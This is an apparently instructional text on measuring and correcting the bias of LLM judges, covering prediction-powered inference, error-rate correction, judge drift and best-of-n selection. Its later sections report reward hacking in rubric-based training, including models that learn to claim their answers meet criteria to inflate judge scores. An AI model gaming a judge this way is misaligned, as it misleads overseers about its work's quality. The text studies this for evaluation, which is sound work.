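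Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge's marks are right for 90 of those answers. The most informative such judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and makes its 10 mistakes on correct ones, so half of the 20 answers it rejects are correct. Its marks have a ρ² of 0.44 with the true ones, so each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge. As the model and judge improve together, this limit approaches two but never passes it, because the judge still makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

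A high agreement rate doesn't remove this limit or even guarantee a benefit. Suppose people prefer A on 80% of comparisons and a judge picks A on a random 80%, without reading the answers. The judge agrees with people 68% of the time and has no directional gap, but its verdicts contain no information about people's choices, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded two only when the judges evaluated the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert verdicts as the reference, it stayed below two for all six models, though it came close for some. In the earlier studies they reviewed, PPI rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.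 These judges are old, but the theorem is about how good the judge is relative to the model under test, so better judges help only if they improve faster than the models.

The theorem doesn't cover some situations, such as when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a team tests a small model with a much stronger judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on label savings rises to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues also let a judge report its confidence instead of a simple verdict. This saved more labels, but the factor stayed below two for models at least as strong as the judge.

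The theorem doesn't apply to systems A and B either, because the panel agrees with people on 74% of comparisons and A's human win rate is only 48%. When two systems are this close, disagreement among people is a different obstacle. If 70% of people prefer one answer in each comparison, and that answer comes from A half the time, even a judge that always sides with the majority has a ρ² of only 0.16. Each human label is then as informative as 1.19 labels without the judge.

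Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on win rates between pairs of models, using judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-4. It saved up to 12.2% of the human labels with an off-the-shelf judge, and up to 24.8% with a judge they had trained further on existing human votes. They show that the share saved equals ρ², so researchers can estimate it from a few human labels before deciding whether to use a judge.

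### Corrections based on few labels

The formulas above assume that the sample is large enough to estimate the weight and the margin of error well. With 20 labels, both can be far off. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which presents the free program evalstats, cites evidence that PPI with very few labels can do worse than the labels alone. The program therefore does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and its author, Ian Arawjo, recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. The program also adjusts the weight to allow for the uncertainty in estimating it, which can slightly reduce statistical power when the judge is very good.

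Thirty labels may be enough for a valid confidence interval, but it will be wide. For a win rate near 50%, an estimate from the human labels alone would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that methods such as PPI, which don't model the judge's error rates, may be imprecise when labels are scarce.

In Arawjo's simulations, the gains from using a judge became useful at a ρ² of about 0.4, and Arawjo considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The panel in the example falls between the two. Its 26% gain may or may not justify the extra work, but an evaluator who already has the panel's verdicts loses little by using them.

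The program's most instructive test used real essays by students learning English. Six LLM judges from six providers scored 860 essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random 30 essays per topic, the panel agreed respectably with trained human raters (weighted kappa 0.66). Standard tests on the panel's scores showed a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The panel had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5. With hundreds of essays, these small errors were enough to produce a statistically significant result.

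After correction with the 120 human scores, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated this with 300 random samples of essays, and the corrected test was significant in only 5% of them, as expected of a test at the 5% level. But the correction had limited benefits. It made 30 human scores per topic about as informative as 47, and tests on the human scores alone produced misleading findings just as rarely.

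The correction would have been necessary even with high agreement. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, false findings from uncorrected scores were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A probable reason is that even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random error.

### Correction compared with voting

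*Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study from Singapore summarised in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared voting with correction on the same judgments. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked good because most of the feedback was valid.

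The researchers wanted to know what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table shows each method's largest error across the models.

| Method | Human labels needed to calculate it | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 14 judges | None | 14.8 points |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges object | None, once the threshold is set | 2.8 points |
| Regression on human labels | Feedback from five models | 1.2 points |

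The worst error before voting was 17.6 points. Majority voting barely helped because the judges shared the same leniency. The rule that lets four judges overrule ten works because it counteracts that leniency, but it would increase the error if the judges were strict. An evaluator needs human labels to learn whether the judges are lenient or strict, and to find that four is a better threshold than two or seven.

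The regression estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled feedback and uses them to infer the share of valid feedback from a new model. This applies the Rogan–Gladen idea to many judges at once. Pooling matters because the correction for a single judge divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, that is only 0.21, which would multiply every error by almost five. The human labels took about 200 hours of work and covered only six models, which is a small number for testing a method that learns from five. The method also assumes that the judges make the same kinds of mistakes on a new model's feedback.

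### Bounds on the remaining error

The human sample also puts bounds on how much more the panel favours A than people do. In the example, the 95% interval for this directional gap runs from 4.3 to 15.7 points. At the lower end, people would choose A on about 54% of comparisons, and more than half of A's 8-point lead over an even split would still be an artefact of the panel. At the upper end, people would choose A on about 42%.

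These intervals treat the 300 verdicts as independent. If the verdicts came from only three people and were equivalent to about 100 independent ones, as in the earlier calculation, the interval for the human win rate would be about 38% to 58%.

If a published evaluation gives only an agreement rate, readers can still infer that the gap is no larger than the disagreement rate, which is 26% in the example. Dorner and colleagues show that agreement alone can't give a tighter bound, because for any agreement rate above 50%, a gap equal to the disagreement rate is possible in at least one direction.

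The limit doubles when a judge scores two systems separately. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of each system's answers could overrate one system by 5 points and underrate the other by 5, so its ranking would be sure to match people's only if the scores differed by more than 10 points. Ranking two systems that differ by 2 points from agreement alone would require more than 99% agreement on each.

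A different kind of bound covers comparisons that people had no chance of judging. The company may have excluded confidential requests, for instance, or requests in a language that none of the raters reads. A random sample of the remaining comparisons contains no evidence about these, however large it is. The worst case is that people would choose B every time on the excluded comparisons, or A every time. If u is the excluded share and the corrected interval for the rest runs from L to U, the overall win rate lies between

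(1 − u) × L and (1 − u) × U + u

| Share of comparisons excluded | Worst-case range for A's human win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43% to 53% |
| 1% | 43% to 53% |
| 5% | 41% to 55% |
| 10% | 39% to 58% |
| 20% | 34% to 62% |

With 10% excluded, the range nearly doubles in width and its upper end almost reaches the panel's 58%. The panel also judged the excluded comparisons, but its verdicts don't narrow the range unless the evaluator makes an assumption about the panel's errors on them. Suppose the panel's win rate for A on these comparisons is also 58%, and the evaluator assumes that the human win rate is within 20 points of that. The overall range then shrinks to about 42% to 56%. The assumption may be sensible, since the measured gap elsewhere is about 10 points, but no data support it for the excluded comparisons, so a report should state it next to the result.

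Comparisons that raters skipped need similar treatment. If raters judged 285 of the 300 sampled comparisons and chose A in 137, A's win rate is 48% among those they judged. Across all 300, it would be 45.7% if the other 15 all went to B and 50.7% if they all went to A, before allowing for chance. Raters may skip long or confusing answers more often than others, so the evaluator can't assume that the missing verdicts would look like the rest.

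Getting verdicts on a few of the missing comparisons is usually better than arguing about assumptions. If the excluded 10% are requests in Portuguese, the company could hire Portuguese speakers to judge a random 50 of those 200. If they chose A about half the time, the estimate for the Portuguese requests would have a margin of roughly 14 points. Those requests make up only a tenth of the pool, so that margin would add little to the overall uncertainty, and the interval would return to about 43% to 53%.

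## When a human check stops being valid

The 300 human verdicts in the example show how one panel judges answers from systems A and B. Suppose the company later replaces A with system C, and the panel prefers C to B in 65% of comparisons. To save money, the company reuses the panel's old error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula and estimates that people prefer C 62% of the time. But C writes longer answers than A, and the panel now matches 90% of people's choices for C and only 60% of their choices for B. People actually prefer C half the time, which produces the panel's 65% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65). Subtracting the old 10-point gap would also give a wrong estimate, 55%.

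### Error rates depend on whose answers the judge reads

Lee and colleagues showed that a judge's error rates can be reused as long as its verdict depends only on whether an answer is good. This condition can fail if the judge also reacts to length or style and is given answers from a different system.

James Fiedler, of the job site Indeed, examined this kind of reuse in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two measures, J and ΔJ. J is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. ΔJ is the difference between the judge's J on one system's answers and on another's.

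Suppose an evaluator corrects system A's score with error rates measured on system B. Let θ be A's true share of good answers, and let Δq₁ and Δq₀ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B. With large samples, the corrected score is off by

(θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀) / J_B

so a poor judge, with a small J, magnifies any mismatch.

Fiedler simulated two systems whose accuracy differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, the borrowed correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which used labels from both systems, produced intervals with close to the nominal 95% coverage throughout.

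The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key took the place of human labels. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

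| Subject | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True difference | Raw scores | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | PPI with labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, the judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Overall, it passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers, when 76.6% were correct. Correcting that pass rate with Qwen's error rates gives (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.395 + 0.988 − 1), or about 25%, which raises the error from 7 points to more than 50. The interval for the difference between the models ran from −49 to −19 points, so an evaluator would have concluded with confidence that the better model was worse. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led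 to the same wrong conclusion. PPI gave the right direction, but its interval (6 to 24 points) still missed the true difference of 4.8.

The evaluator could have seen the problem from the diagnostics in biology, where ΔJ was clearly different from zero, but not in math, where the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to +0.02 and so included zero. The borrowed correction still put Qwen ahead in math, although the two models were almost tied. In law, the raw difference was right only because the judge overrated both models by about the same amount.

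Fiedler therefore treats J and ΔJ as warning signals that can't certify a comparison. Estimating them also takes many labels. With about 430 labelled questions per model in math, the margin of error for ΔJ was still 0.13. With 150 per system and a judge that is right 80% of the time, it would be about 0.18. A team with enough labels to show that the error rates match can usually correct each system separately. Fiedler proves that PPI with borrowed labels becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so it has the same problem.

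### New judge versions, prompts and topics

Human verdicts remain usable when the judge changes, because they describe the answers. The company can run a new judge on the same 300 comparisons and recalculate the gap without asking people again. It should do this even for a newer version of the same model, which may differ from the old one in ways other than being stricter.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the top 30% of research proposals as scored by old and new versions of three open models using the same prompt. Rerunning the same version also changes some of the selection, so the last column shows the additional change from switching versions.

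| Version change | Average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Added by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | 59% | 14 points |

The new version of Gemma was much stricter on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient on the strongest, but these opposite changes were not visible in its average score. The new version of Mistral still wrote specific comments about each proposal, but it gave them all similar scores. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and on code reviews the same version easily distinguished good work from bad.

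Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge on a small set of items of known quality, which takes about 200 calls. If the scores cluster at one value, the evaluator shouldn't use the judge. If the items' ranking has changed, the evaluator should rescore everything, but if only the overall level of the scores has shifted, recalibrating is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. They correctly found in the trial that GPT-5.5 was stricter, but they estimated the shift at 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 in a larger run.

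Prompts matter as much. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) instructed a judge to choose the lower score when undecided between two scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, its helpfulness scores for assistant answers fell by 0.15 and its overall scores for summaries fell by 0.23, so a correction measured on one kind of text would have been wrong for the other.

A judge can also come to agree less with people when its model and prompt stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and attributes it to changes in the incoming cases. Suppose the panel's 10-point gap is the average of a 20-point gap on complaints, which make up a fifth of requests, and a 7.5-point gap on everything else. If complaints grow to half of all requests, the average gap rises to almost 14 points. *PromptOps* also warns that revising a prompt to fix known failures can make the judge worse on cases it used to handle well.

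### How selection enlarges a bias

The company may also use the panel to choose answers, for example by generating several and sending the customer the one with the highest score. Suppose each answer's score is

score = quality + bias

where quality is what customers value and bias is what only the judge values. Across answers to the same request, both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, they are independent, and their variances are 1 and 0.25. A human check on ordinary answers would find no average bias at all.

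The score then has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.766 standard deviations above the average, so the winning score is 1.766 × 1.118, or 1.97, above the average. Quality accounts for 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the variance and therefore 80% of this gain, and bias accounts for the other 20%.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in bias |
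|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |

Selection improves the answers here, but it also gives them a bias that the unselected answers did not have on average. A second judge with the same bias would also measure the full 1.97, while customers, or a judge with unrelated biases, would find only 1.58.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge picked the best of eight answers in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with a fixed set of reference answers. Winners chosen by the paper's judge did 7.6 points better than those chosen by a judge trained with a common reinforcement-learning method. Some of that improvement may come from a preference the paper's judge shares with Sonnet, and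 only human verdicts on the selected answers could show how much.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

Training applies the same pressure many thousands of times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses almost the same equation as above, with random noise added, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias term instead of the quality term.

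This can make a judge less accurate on the model it is training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the model earned a reward for each one the judge marked as met. Three stronger models from different companies served as the reference.

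Before training, the weaker of two judges, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the model being trained had just begun to earn credit for. All three reference models rejected 39% of these credits at the first checkpoint and 65% at the last. The judge's scores kept rising, but the model's results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

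Even with the stronger judge, language models that scored answers against the criteria preferred the trained model, while those that judged the answers as a whole preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Language models made all of these comparisons. The three reference models agreed with human graders about as well as graders agree with one another, but that doesn't establish whether people would prefer the trained model or the original.

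Checks that don't depend on a judge's preferences can limit the problem. Weng and colleagues used a reward that combined a language model's scores with the results of programs that test explicit requirements such as length limits. The judge's preferences can inflate only the part of that reward that comes from the language model.

The inflation can be large. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some trained models learned to state that their answers were correct or met the criteria. When a language model regraded the answers flagged for such claims, with instructions not to reward the claims alone, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes criteria harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of them at each training step. This would not remove a preference that affects every criterion, such as a preference for a confident tone.

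### When the judge is related to the training data

A developer can introduce a judge's preferences without using the judge to score anything. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

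The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. For students based on Mistral-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%. GPT-4o and Llama scored near zero, but this doesn't show that they were fair, because the score doesn't use human verdicts and two judges with the same preferences would also score zero.

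| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The training method mattered too. The score fell to 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from. Leakage also grew steadily with the share of model-written training data, with no safe threshold.

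Hiding the systems' names would not help, because the judges could barely recognise their students' answers. But the answers did carry traces of their origin, since a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini.

Li and colleagues also compared a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 with one based on human votes. Three Vicuna models, which they call GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher when GPT-4 was the judge. Three models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but developers seldom disclose their training data, so an evaluator often can't know whether a judge is related to a system. It is therefore safer to check the judge against a human-rated sample that includes that system's outputs.

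### Reference labels written by models

Some studies measure a judge against labels from other language models. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, and they call their panel a stronger reference but not ground truth. The distinction matters because judges often make the same mistakes, as Kohli found.

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the reference labels are right on 90%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 74% of the questions. If the judge repeats every mistake in the labels, they agree on 90%. Agreement with the labels can therefore understate the judge's accuracy by 6 points or overstate it by 10. Anyone relying on such a benchmark should first have people label a random sample of it, including items on which all the models agreed.

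### When to collect new human verdicts

| What changed | Are the old human verdicts still useful? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, version or prompt | Yes | Run the new judge on the same comparisons and recalculate the gap |
| One of the systems | Only for the old pair | Collect verdicts on a random sample that includes the new system |
| Mix of requests | Yes, for types of request already covered | Reweight those types and collect verdicts on new ones |
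| Answers selected by the judge, or a system trained on its verdicts | No | Collect blind verdicts on the new answers, and repeat during long training runs |
| The customers, or what counts as better | No | Start again with suitable raters and instructions |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Yes | Keep a small rolling sample |

For the rolling sample, the company could have people judge 25 random comparisons a week. At the earlier disagreement rate, one week's gap has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a single bad week is weak evidence of a problem. After 12 weeks, with 300 verdicts, the margin is under 6 points. Comparing two consecutive quarters would reliably reveal a change of about 11 points or more.

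*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a larger version, with about 300 items a week. The sample is weighted towards new catalogue items, where drift is most likely. The judge passes if its agreement with people stays within the range of people's agreement with one another. The judge passed every week of a large online test, but the reviewers still found recurring faults that the agreement rate had not revealed.

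Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Because the items and their labels don't change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. The fixed set can't reveal new kinds of request or a changed system, so the company also needs the rolling sample.

Testing for drift after every new score causes false alarms. In Li's simulations, a standard test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window, raised an alarm in 67% to 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets with imaginary money. It starts with one unit and bets at each rescoring that the judge has moved. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. The company can therefore look at the total as often as it likes. (With several scores to watch, the threshold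 has to be higher.)

With 200 labelled items, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of text. The labels also need to be renewed occasionally, because people's standards may change.

Some human labels must stay out of training and out of any work on the judge. A sample used to choose a judge or tune its prompt can't check that judge fairly. The recommendation system's weekly labels also go into the pool for tuning its judge, so each batch is an independent check only until it is added. Human labels can be valuable in training, and *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses them to separate what people want from a judge's own deviations. But measuring the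 outcome requires different labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used the correct answers almost only for measurement, and could therefore show that a model's accuracy was falling while its reward from the judge was rising.
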